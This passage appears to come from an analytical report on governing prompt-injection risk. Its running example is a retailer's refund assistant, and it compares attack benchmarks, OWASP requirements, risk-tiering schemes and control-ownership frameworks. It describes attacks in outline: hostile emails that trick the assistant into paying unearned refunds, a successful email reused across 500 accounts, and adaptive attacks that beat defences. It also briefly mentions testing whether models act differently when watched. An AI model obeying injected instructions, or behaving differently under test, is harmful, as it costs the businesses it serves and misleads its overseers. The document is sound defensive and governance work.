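Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. That caution applies to a different number, which the retailer would probably find more attractive. In the fixed benchmark's tool-use scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.0% of the time. The benchmark includes unintended financial transactions, but nobody wrote its attacks for this retailer's refund policy, system prompt and order lookup. The caution also applies to Anthropic's best browser result, in which none of the attacks worked in 110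 test environments with all the safeguards on. Testers had first developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they were not designed to beat the safeguards.

Published numbers can also be wrong, and they can go out of date because models change quickly. Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning but were labelled as not using it. Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported prompt-injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. A retailer whose vendor moved to the new model that day would have had a ten-week-old test report on a different model.

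### OWASP's verification standard

Most retailers could not design a test like Gray Swan's, so supporters of measured resistance need a standard that sets out what ordinary companies should check. Two candidates from formal standards bodies are ISO/IEC 24029 and the planned European standard prEN 18282. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is free, and its version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, all intended to be testable. OWASP states that the standard is "not a governance framework". It supplies technical controls to use alongside governance documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

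Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that deal with customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, so it fits the refund assistant. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other settings where sophisticated attackers are expected. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production.

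Chapter 11 covers adversarial robustness. A translator's site carried an earlier text of it in March 2026, under the title *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, and version 1.0 may differ in wording and numbering. The requirements in that text most relevant to an attacked assistant are:

| Level | What the assessor verifies |
|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation runs a version-controlled set of hostile prompts on every model update or release. It tests models in high-risk functions against known attacks. It limits how fast one user can send repeated queries. |
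| 2 | An automated check flags any rise in harmful output beyond a defined threshold. The system screens outside inputs for anomalies, and reviews high-risk actions before it takes them. A prompt injection cannot switch that review off. |
| 3 | Adaptive attacks confirm "no measurable robustness loss across releases". Safety-critical parts have certified bounds where the design allows. Tests check whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. |

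Several of these are more exact than anything in the frameworks discussed so far. The Level 1 rule about updates would catch the change the vendor made a week after the retailer's test, if the vendor announced it. Reviewing high-risk actions also limits what a successful injection can do. Beard reports that a separate chapter on agents adds a kill switch and human approval for high-impact actions.

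The levels are harder to defend, because adaptive attacks appear only at Level 3 in the March text. A retailer that followed OWASP's advice and aimed for Level 2 could therefore test its refund assistant only against known attacks, the method that produced near-zero figures for defences that later failed. OWASP may have judged that small companies can't afford adaptive testing, and Nasr and colleagues agree that large-scale human testing is expensive, but skipping adaptive tests seems unwise for an assistant that pays money to strangers.

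The Level 3 requirement also measures change from one release to the next. An assistant that failed against 90% of adaptive attacks in both March and June would have no measurable loss of robustness. The chapter's closest approach to an absolute standard is a privacy requirement that attackers trying to work out whether a particular record was in the training data should do no better than random guessing. Injected instructions have no such natural reference point, so an organisation has to choose its own threshold.

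### A result holds only for the attacks tried

The main objection to governing by test results is that a pass covers only the attacks somebody thought of. Nasr and colleagues concede this about their own methods. They write that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most a good evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A system may therefore be approved only because its testers didn't think of an attack that would have worked. Making approval depend on the result could make this worse, because developers would train their models on the official test and companies would look for testers who are easy to satisfy.

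Supporters can answer that the objection applies only to tests the system passes. If a tester gets an unearned refund out of the assistant, the retailer knows for certain that it can be done. No signature or certificate could have shown this, and later criticism of the test's method doesn't change it. This good reply suggests that failed tests should carry more weight in blocking a release than passed tests do in permitting one.

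A pass is still useful if the report describes the attacker. Readers learn almost nothing from "We found no vulnerabilities", but they can use a limited claim such as "Three experienced testers knew the system prompt and the defences, worked for ten days and made 3,000 attempts without a wrongful refund". That result suggests that a petty fraudster would probably give up, though the retailer learns much less from it about organised criminals who plan to reuse a successful email across 500 accounts.

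The harder problem is that a strong enough attacker can currently defeat almost any system. The stronger version of Shade breached at least 36 of 40 scenarios against each of the four models without probes, and at least 35 with them. A rule that no capable attacker may ever succeed would keep all four models out of similar work. A looser rule would have to be based on a weaker attacker or allow some successes, and the choice depends on how much harm a breach would do. The retailer can learn from the test that one attempt in eight gets through, but its managers still have to work out whether a €200 ceiling, a limit on payments per hour and a quick response from staff make that loss bearable.

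## What a risk tier should measure

Skilled attack testers are expensive, and a retailer with 40 AI tools cannot afford 3,000 hostile attempts on each, so it uses risk tiers to decide which tools get the most testing. If the tiers measure the wrong thing, the testers may spend ten days on a harmless tool while its refund assistant gets a routine annual check. Framework writers have proposed five main things to measure: what the system is for, how much harm it could do, how much it does on its own, how easily attackers can reach it, and how capable its model is.

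### What each measure catches and misses

Intended use is the easiest measure to apply, because a company knows what a system is for before writing any code. The EU's AI Act mostly classifies systems this way. It covers uses that can hurt people even if nobody attacks the system, such as sorting job applications. But the refund assistant's intended use is to pay valid refunds, and a fraudster tries to make it do something else.

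Possible harm is a broader measure, since it includes a leaked order history as well as a lost payment. But it is hard to decide how far to follow the consequences. For a wrongful refund, an honest product owner might write down €200 for one payment or €100,000 for 500. Harm also leaves out likelihood. A payroll system that no outsider can reach could have the same worst case as an assistant that reads email from anybody.

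*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for measuring autonomy because it multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction, so two equally capable systems can pose very different risks. Its scale runs from level 0, where a system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, create further agents or modify its own deployment. The refund assistant fits level 3, where a system operates for long periods with delegated authority over external actions. Levels 3 and 4 can put a system in a higher tier than its capability alone would. But a low autonomy rating can give false reassurance, because a clerk who had to approve every refund would probably approve the kettle complaint too.

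Exposure covers whether strangers can put text or files in front of the model, how many attempts they get and what they learn from the replies. It comes closest to separating the risk of attack from the risk of accident. But a tier based on exposure alone would be too high for a public chatbot that only gives a shop's opening hours, because an attacker who took control of it would gain almost nothing.

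A model's capability matters for dangers that don't depend on how the customer uses it, such as helping a criminal break into computers. But the retailer's drafting tool and refund assistant may run on the same model, even though only the assistant can pay out money.

### The highest rating, a weighted score or a list

Most schemes use several of these factors, so they need a rule for combining them. Under FIPS 199, the US federal standard for categorizing the security of federal information and systems, an agency rates the potential impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system, so a single high rating makes it high-impact, according to the vendor Knox Systems.

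A retailer using this method might rate a leak of order histories as moderate, wrongful refunds as moderate, and an outage as low because staff could answer the emails themselves. Its assistant would then be a moderate-impact system. If the retailer later let the assistant read medical notes attached to returns and rated a leak of those notes as high, the whole system would become high-impact, even if an outage was still rated low.

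Averaging the factor scores would hide that change. Suppose a company scores 12 factors from 1 to 3, with 3 the most severe, and its middle tier starts at an average of 1.5. A system that scores 3 on one factor and 1 on the other eleven averages 1.17 and lands in the lowest tier. It would need a 3 on three factors to reach the middle tier, or on six if the form had 24 factors. A team could therefore lower its system's tier by adding questions on which the system scores 1.

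The highest-rating rule has the opposite fault. If each of 12 factors independently had a 10% chance of a top score, 72% of systems would have at least one top score and land in the top tier (1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72). The retailer would again have too many systems to choose among.

A weighted score tries to avoid both faults. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for the AI agents that banks use:

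*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the greatest potential harm from a wrong or attacker-induced output, from 1 to 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 to 5. *T* is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool scores from 0.5, if it reads internal data, to 5, if it takes irreversible actions. The maximum score is 38. Tier 1, here the highest, starts at 28.5, and Tier 2 starts at 15.2.

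An impact of 6 seems fair for the refund assistant, since a 5 describes an agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker and a 10 describes one that can write directly to a trading system. Its autonomy is about 4, because exceptions go to staff but most routine payments go unreviewed. The order lookup adds 0.5 and the refund tool adds 5. The score is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 16.6, which is Tier 2. With an impact of 5, it would be 14.2, which is Tier 3, the lowest. So a one-point difference in a judgment about harm changes the tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj require prompt-injection tests for Tier 1 agents and only checks on the distribution of outputs for Tier 3.

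They also say they have proved that having many tools can never by itself raise an agent's tier, because tools add at most 8 points and Tier 2 starts at 15.2. This proves it only for agents that score very low on impact and autonomy. Five more read-only lookups would raise the assistant from 14.2 to 15.2 and move it into Tier 2. Oddly, the cap also gives four tools that make irreversible payments the same score as 60 that only read internal data. A more serious problem for systems under attack is that the formula has no term for exposure. The assistant would score 16.6 even if only the retailer's own staff could write to it.

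A list avoids the arithmetic because its drafters have already judged which combinations matter. It is quick to check and hard to game by averaging, but it misses whatever the drafters left out. The AI Act's list, for example, omits customer refunds.

### The TrustX framework

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the highest-rating rule for AI agents. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The last column of the table applies this rubric to the refund assistant.

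| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 3 |
| Decision scope | The specific task | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 2 |
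| Blast radius | One user or a small group | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Orchestrates fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Inference across sessions | 1 |
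| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 2 |

The total is 23 and the average 1.92, but a single score of 3 puts a system in Tier 3, the highest. So does the top level of a separate five-level autonomy scale, where the user can only watch. A system whose highest score is 2 goes into Tier 2, and one that scores 1 throughout goes into Tier 1. The assessor also calculates the average, but this can't help to separate the lower two tiers, as Liu and colleagues say it does, because every Tier 1 system averages exactly 1.

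Tier 1 requires controls such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may also require board approval.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows why they distrust averages. Their sample decision-support system averages only 1.42 but goes into Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. Their sample transaction agent is harder to defend. Under their rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, yet this agent makes purchases and payments and gets a 1 for action authority. It also gets a 1 for blast radius, although Liu and colleagues discuss customer-facing agents of this type, and it ends up in Tier 2. They class customer service agents that resolve tickets independently as autonomous agents, in Tier 3. The refund assistant is both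 kinds of agent, so a product owner who copied the Tier 2 example could avoid third-party validation. Liu and colleagues do tell users to score the particular system rather than its type, and they acknowledge that different users may score the same system differently.

Liu and colleagues place four of their seven sample systems in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. They rate even a tool that suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject as medium-risk. They expect the objection that this is too restrictive, and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That is a good reason not to average the ratings, but it is less help to a retailer with one team of testers that must decide which of its 40 tools to test first.

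External exposure is on their list for future versions. "Public-facing" appears under blast radius, but it describes how far harm could spread, not who can send the system instructions.

### FRAME and its six applications

FRAME starts from the attacker. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, score each possible attack on a machine-learning system for one chosen attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Someone who knows the system, but need not know about attacks on AI, fills in a questionnaire about its design, its defences and the harm that different failures would cause. Software then does the rest:

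1. It estimates feasibility by multiplying the scores for everything the attack requires, such as access to inputs or feedback from the model. It puts the results on a logarithmic scale and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.
2. It looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research, giving more weight to closer matches.
3. It multiplies feasibility, success rate and impact, and scales the result to a score out of 10.

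An attack with a feasibility of 0.9, a success rate of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8 would score 3.6. For attacks that work both digitally and physically, the software combines the two likelihoods first. If the attacker sees only the model's final decisions, any attack that needs the model's internal scores gets zero.

The printed formula for impact appears to contain a mistake. It subtracts each harm's severity from one and multiplies the results, so worse attacks get lower scores, although Shapira and colleagues write that they should get higher ones. They probably meant to subtract that product from one. For two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9.

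FRAME was tested on six systems in use at different organisations: a model that scores product reviews, a malware classifier for email, a traffic controller for mobile networks, an image-quality ranker, a satellite beam controller and a product-relevance classifier. Developers and researchers who worked with each system answered the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the five top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three experts on attacks also reviewed the results together.

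For the review-scoring model, the attacker was someone posing as a buyer. The highest-scoring attack, at 5.98, was to keep submitting altered reviews and watch which ones the shop displayed highest. Attacks that slowed the system down scored below 3. The developers agreed with this ranking because customers would quickly notice a slow page but might never notice manipulated reviews. When Shapira and colleagues assumed that the shop had retrained the model on hostile examples, cutting the success rate to 30%, the score for the top attack fell to 1.80 and the attacks on speed ranked highest.

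Across the six systems, the owners consistently agreed with the rankings and the experts rated accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the people who judged each ranking had supplied its inputs, and the experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their own. In a fairer test, the experts would have ranked the attacks first. Nobody compared the scores with real incidents.

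The success rates are also a concern because Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. About 56% of the publications are about computer vision, so the refund assistant would have to rely on looser matches. The success rate also depends heavily on which paper is chosen, because adaptive attacks can beat defences that stop nearly all fixed attacks.

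FRAME handles exposure better than the other schemes because it accounts for what a particular attacker can access and see. But it ranks the attacks on one system rather than sorting systems into tiers. As described, it rescales feasibility across that system's attacks, so the easiest attack gets a 1 even if the system is well protected. The retailer could use FRAME to plan a test of the refund assistant, but not to decide whether the assistant or the payroll system should go first.

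### Capability thresholds attach a tier to the model

The companies that build the most capable models assign risk tiers to the models themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that most developers' policies describe levels of dangerous capability that require new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical. In OpenAI's short definitions, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

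On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a model called Astra. It tightened security and paused some of the work before it had settled the rating. Astra had scored perfectly on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then directed it to attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

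Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the released model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had the lower risk rating, High. A retailer that used the ratings to judge vulnerability would have picked the more vulnerable model for its refund assistant.

The thresholds are about what somebody could do with a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses them for weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research, and in April Google added a lower set of "tracked" levels for some of these risks. The thresholds have little to do with a case involving a €190 kettle, but that isn't a fault in them, because they were written for other risks.

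Developers have also found that capability doesn't divide neatly into tiers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer sets a fixed list of controls for each future level, because the company found such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic made an earlier change, recorded in the policy's changelog, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". One of its current thresholds depends partly on use, since it applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

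### Where the refund assistant ends up

| Scheme | What mainly sets the tier | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A list of uses | Probably outside the high-risk tier |
| EC-Council | Autonomy | Conditional, or arguably autonomous |
| FIPS 199 | The worst of three impacts | Moderate |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Weighted impact, autonomy and tools | Middle tier, or lowest if impact is 5 |
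| Liu and colleagues | The highest of twelve scores | Highest tier |
| Developers' thresholds | The model's dangerous capabilities | Same tier as any other tool on that model |

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the schemes serve different purposes. But a company that uses any one of these tiers to decide which systems to test against attacks could easily leave out the assistant.

Two yes-or-no questions would probably work better for that purpose: whether a stranger can put content in front of the model, and whether the system can do or reveal something a stranger would want. The answer to both is yes for the refund assistant and no for the drafting tool. The opening-hours chatbot gets a yes only to the first, and the payroll system only to the second. A company could attack-test every system with two yeses before release, whatever its tier, and use possible harm to decide how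 long the testers spend on it. The first question needs care, because a supplier's invoice that the payroll system reads is also a stranger's content.

### New tools, new models and the temptation to rate low

A risk tier can become outdated within hours. If the retailer lets the assistant change delivery addresses, a fraudster could steal a television instead of €200. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess a system when its capabilities, tools or deployment change. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose automating this with software that scans an agent's configuration and recalculates its tier after every edit.

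A new model version leaves the assistant's use, tools and exposure unchanged, so most schemes would keep the same tier, even though the assistant needs new attack tests. When an agent's underlying model changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend the agent until it passes its tests again. Google reassesses a new version of its own models only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could also undermine the case for accepting the risk. That rule is sensible for weapons risks, but a retailer that copied it would miss an update that made the model easier to fool without making it more capable.

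The person who knows a system best usually wants a low rating. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner assign the impact score and the chief risk officer countersign it, so the product owner has to persuade someone else to accept a low score. A team might also seek lower ratings by splitting the refund assistant into one agent that reads emails and another that pays, then rating each separately. Liu and colleagues prevent this by giving a group of agents the tier of its highest-rated member.

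Fixing the criteria early helps too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers define measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. Providers still choose how much risk to accept. Factual questions are harder to manipulate than scores. An auditor can check whether the assistant answers emails by sending it one, but has no such test for whether an impact is a 5 or a 6.

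### What would show that one scheme is better

None of these schemes has been shown to predict attacks. Liu and colleagues scored typical profiles, Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents, and the support for FRAME comes from expert opinion.

To compare the schemes, researchers would first give the same system descriptions to several independent raters. If half of them put the refund assistant in the middle tier and half in the top one, the scheme cannot predict much. The researchers would then rate several hundred live systems under every scheme, seal the ratings, and record attacks and losses for a year or two. The best scheme would most often rate the systems that attackers later exploited above those they didn't.

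Differences in controls and monitoring would distort the result. High-tier systems get stronger controls, so a good scheme might appear to fail because those controls stopped the attacks it predicted. High-tier systems are also monitored more closely, so their owners would notice more of the attacks. The researchers would have to record each system's controls and compare systems whose controls are similar. They would also need many systems. If 2% suffered a serious attack each year, 500 systems would yield about ten cases, too few to show which of two reasonable schemes is better.

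The retailer could get a rougher answer much sooner by having the same testers spend one day attacking each of its 40 tools. It could then check which scheme gave the highest ranks to the tools where the testers could have done the most damage. This would not show which tools real fraudsters prefer, but it would reveal the mistake if a scheme had ranked the refund assistant near the bottom.

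## Who should own a control against attack

After a day of attack tests on each of its 40 tools, the retailer might conclude that the refund assistant needs better protection, but it would still have to decide who should provide it. Engineers could filter the incoming emails, the fraud team could watch the payments, finance could lower the €200 ceiling, and the vendor could retrain the model, so each could reasonably think another should act first.

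### Being accountable, operating, testing and accepting

People use the word "owner" for several jobs. For example, a cut-out might stop the assistant's payments after 30 refunds in an hour. The head of customer service is accountable for it and has to explain what happened if it was off during a fraud. An engineer operates it by setting the limit and responding to alarms. A tester tries to get past it, and might point out that a fraudster taking 20 refunds an hour could use up 500 accounts in 25 hours, perhaps without triggering it. The finance director accepts the remaining risk, which includes losing up to €6,000 in an hour before the cut-out stops payments.

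In a small company, one person may have to do two of these jobs. Operating and testing are a poor combination even if the person is honest, because an engineer who tests their own cut-out will probably try the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

Accepting a risk is the easiest of these jobs to do without noticing. If 50 hostile emails fail and the testers stop there, somebody has in effect decided that 50 is enough. Martino Lena (2026) similarly argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers of the most advanced models shape their safety by choosing when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation, but don't have to disclose these as choices. At the retailer, the finance director can easily fix this by signing a sentence that states how many attempts the testers made and what loss the company will tolerate.

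The finance director can accept the risk of losing the company's own €6,000 in this way, but not the risk that a customer's order history leaks, because the customer has not agreed to it.

### RACI charts and the three lines model

A responsibility matrix lists tasks down the side and people across the top. In the usual version, RACI, each cell contains a letter: R for whoever is responsible for the work, A for whoever is accountable for the result, C for people to consult beforehand and I for people to inform afterwards. Each task should normally have exactly one A. For the pre-release attack test, the testers would get the R, the manager responsible for the assistant the A, the fraud team and the vendor a C, and the customer service staff an I.

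RACI has no letter for testing a control or for accepting the risk it leaves. A company can work around this by giving the cut-out three rows (run it, test it, accept the remaining loss) and making a different role accountable for each. A harder problem is that the chart can make someone accountable for a control they have no power to change. If the retailer makes its manager accountable for how well the vendor's model resists hidden instructions, the chart looks complete, but the manager cannot retrain the model.

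The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020, divides responsibility by department instead of by task. The business units that run an activity also manage its risks. Specialists in risk, security and compliance advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, who are independent of both groups, report to the board on whether the arrangement works. At the retailer, customer service would manage the risk of refund fraud, the security team would challenge its controls, and internal audit would check that the security team had actually done so.

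The model's three groups check one another's work, which makes good controls more likely but doesn't replace them. Its older name, "three lines of defence", wrongly suggests that an attacker has to get through three barriers. A hostile email goes straight to the assistant, and no risk officer or auditor sees it before the money leaves.

The divisions are also less clear in practice. Grant Thornton's *Provision 29* draws on the firm's work with companies preparing for a new British reporting rule on internal controls. It describes recurring ambiguity about who is accountable, particularly when group functions, business units or outside suppliers share a responsibility. Grant Thornton sells advice on this problem and gives no figures, but the refund assistant involves all three of these groups. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* asks boards to agree which senior staff own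 cyber risks, define how much risk to take, and make sure that somebody routinely assesses information from suppliers.

### What banks do about a model's owner and its validator

Banks have separated these jobs for longer than most companies have. They use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold in reserve, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money before anyone notices. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, its guidance on this risk. Under that guidance, the business unit that used a credit model typically owned it, and the people who validated the model generally had no part in building or using it and no stake in whether it passed.

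The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other banking agencies, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The most useful idea for the retailer is "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to the letter, describes this as critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The engineer who built the refund assistant has the expertise but not the independence. A junior tester in another department may have both but lack the standing to delay a launch after finding that one hostile email in 200 gets a refund.

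SR 26-2 gives banks a fairly free hand in how they organise validation. It states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisation chart, which is right, since a separate department can run a weak test. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance, although they may still act against unsafe practices. But because the guidance is not binding, it gives a validator less support in a dispute with a more senior colleague.

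It also doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which a footnote excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should let their existing risk management guide how they control such systems. The guidance applies to other kinds of AI, so it probably covers a bank's fraud-scoring model but not a refund assistant built on a language model. It wouldn't cover the €200 ceiling either, because its definition of a model excludes simple deterministic rules.

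American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. The regulators plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026).

Even if the agencies extended the guidance, only half of it would apply easily to the refund assistant. The separation of roles fits well, as does the rule that a bank should validate a vendor's model even when the vendor won't reveal its code or data. But bank validators rely heavily on comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, and a year of correct refunds to honest customers is very weak evidence of how the assistant would respond to fraudsters.

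### Measure 8.1 of the EU's code of practice

The EU has applied a similar division to the companies that develop the most capable models. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with "systemic risk", which roughly means dangers specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have duties for such models. The retailer's vendor may be one of them, but the retailer is not.

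Measure 8.1 requires these providers to define four responsibilities and allocate them across the organisation, from the board to the operational teams and any internal or external auditors. It also describes an arrangement under which a provider is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
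| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, with parts delegated to operational managers |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking that work, including by assessing risks | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

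This is close to the three lines model with the board added. Ownership goes to the people with the strongest reason to launch because only they can redesign or postpone the product. To guard against that incentive, an executive who has no product to launch does the monitoring. None of the four definitions covers the power to accept the remaining risk, so a provider still has to decide who has it.

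Smaller companies get easier terms. One board member can be responsible for oversight, and the board can provide assurance itself by periodically reviewing the arrangements. These companies still need an executive to monitor the risks, but their terms don't repeat the ban on that executive also running research or products.

Measure 8.2 also requires that the people with these responsibilities have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This matters for attack testing because a team that can run only 50 attempts can't find out much, whatever its position in the organisation.

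Terms such as "suitable" and "as appropriate" leave a provider considerable discretion. On 28 October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted all three measures in this part of the code, concentrating on Measure 8.1 because it most needed clarifying. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It also notes where the measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for implementing each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 only.

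A checklist works for some parts of Measure 8.1. An organisation chart would show whether the chief risk officer also runs research. It is much harder to check whether that officer could stop a release, and the best evidence would probably be an occasion when they did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of criteria for rating developers' safety policies, has the same problem. It rates companies on having an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board risk committee, but largely by checking whether their frameworks include them. A company could therefore score well even if its risk officer had no influence in practice.

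Martino Lena notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documentation from these providers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But these powers will be of limited help to the retailer. A stolen €190 is not a systemic risk, so the vendor could follow Measure 8.1 perfectly and still have nobody in charge of stopping hidden instructions in a shop's emails.

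### How the AI Controls Matrix divides work between companies

RACI charts and Measure 8.1 allocate work within one organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix also divides work among the companies in a supply chain. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has separate guidance for model providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers (which supply the layer connecting models to tools and data) and AI customers.

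On security boundaries for agents, for example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend isolating training systems to prevent tampering with the model's parameters. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommend filtering prompts and limiting how fast users can send them. All parties should define what each agent may reach, record who owns each control and test whether the boundaries hold.

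Much of a customer's work is checking other companies' work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell customers to read the provider's audit reports, ask for evidence of its safety measures, track whether it fixes critical findings, and confirm that the fixes deal with the risks in the customer's own use.

The retailer has two of these roles. It is a customer of the vendor, and it is an application provider because it built the refund assistant. It may overlook the second role because its main business is selling kettles. If it followed only the customer guidance, it might read the vendor's audit report carefully but never limit how many emails one account can send.

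The guidance is less specific than its length suggests. For checking a system's outputs, for example, it gives model providers and application providers the same six paragraphs on scope, roles, documents, reviews, training and quality, then adds one short paragraph specific to each.

The control most relevant to prompt injection is AIS-15, which calls for mechanisms that let a model clearly distinguish users' instructions from data and system instructions. Suggested methods include tagging text and putting marker strings around it. These methods are related to Spotlighting, a defense that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks almost always beat. An application provider can tag every email correctly, but only the model's developer can train the model to respect the tags.

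### Who owns what for the refund assistant

One way to divide the work is to give each task to whoever is best placed to do it. Under the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), developers and the companies that build on their models should each take the tasks for which they have enough information, capability or opportunity to act, or substantially more of these than others in the chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* proposes similar principles for dividing legal duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

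Companies may negotiate a quite different division of responsibility. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the companies that deploy their systems, even though those companies are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. One example is a mid-sized retailer that signs a large vendor's standard terms.

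Applied to the refund assistant, the principle gives roughly this result:

| Control | Who can change it | Who is accountable | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore hidden instructions | The vendor | An executive at the vendor | The vendor, then the retailer's security team on the finished assistant |
| Marking emails as untrusted text | The retailer adds the marks, and the vendor trains the model to respect them | The assistant's manager, for the marks only | The retailer's security team |
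| Restricting the assistant to order lookups and refunds | The retailer | The assistant's manager | The retailer's security team |
| The €200 ceiling and the hourly cut-out | The retailer | The head of customer service | The retailer's security team |
| Checking the order in the payment software | The retailer | The head of payments | The retailer's security team |
| Attack-testing again after a model update | The vendor gives notice, and the retailer arranges the tests | The assistant's manager | Internal audit, which checks that the tests happened |
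| Switching the assistant off | The retailer | The head of customer service, though the shift manager may act alone | The security team, in an unannounced drill |

The finance director accepts the loss that could still occur with all of these controls in place. The director should see the whole table, because accepting the risk one row at a time would hide the total loss.

The retailer's strongest controls are the ones that work even if the model is fooled every time. If the payment software checks each order, a fraudster needs a real purchase for every refund. The ceiling and the cut-out limit losses in any one hour. The retailer doesn't need the vendor's permission for these controls, so it should probably start with them rather than with a long negotiation about how the vendor trains its model.

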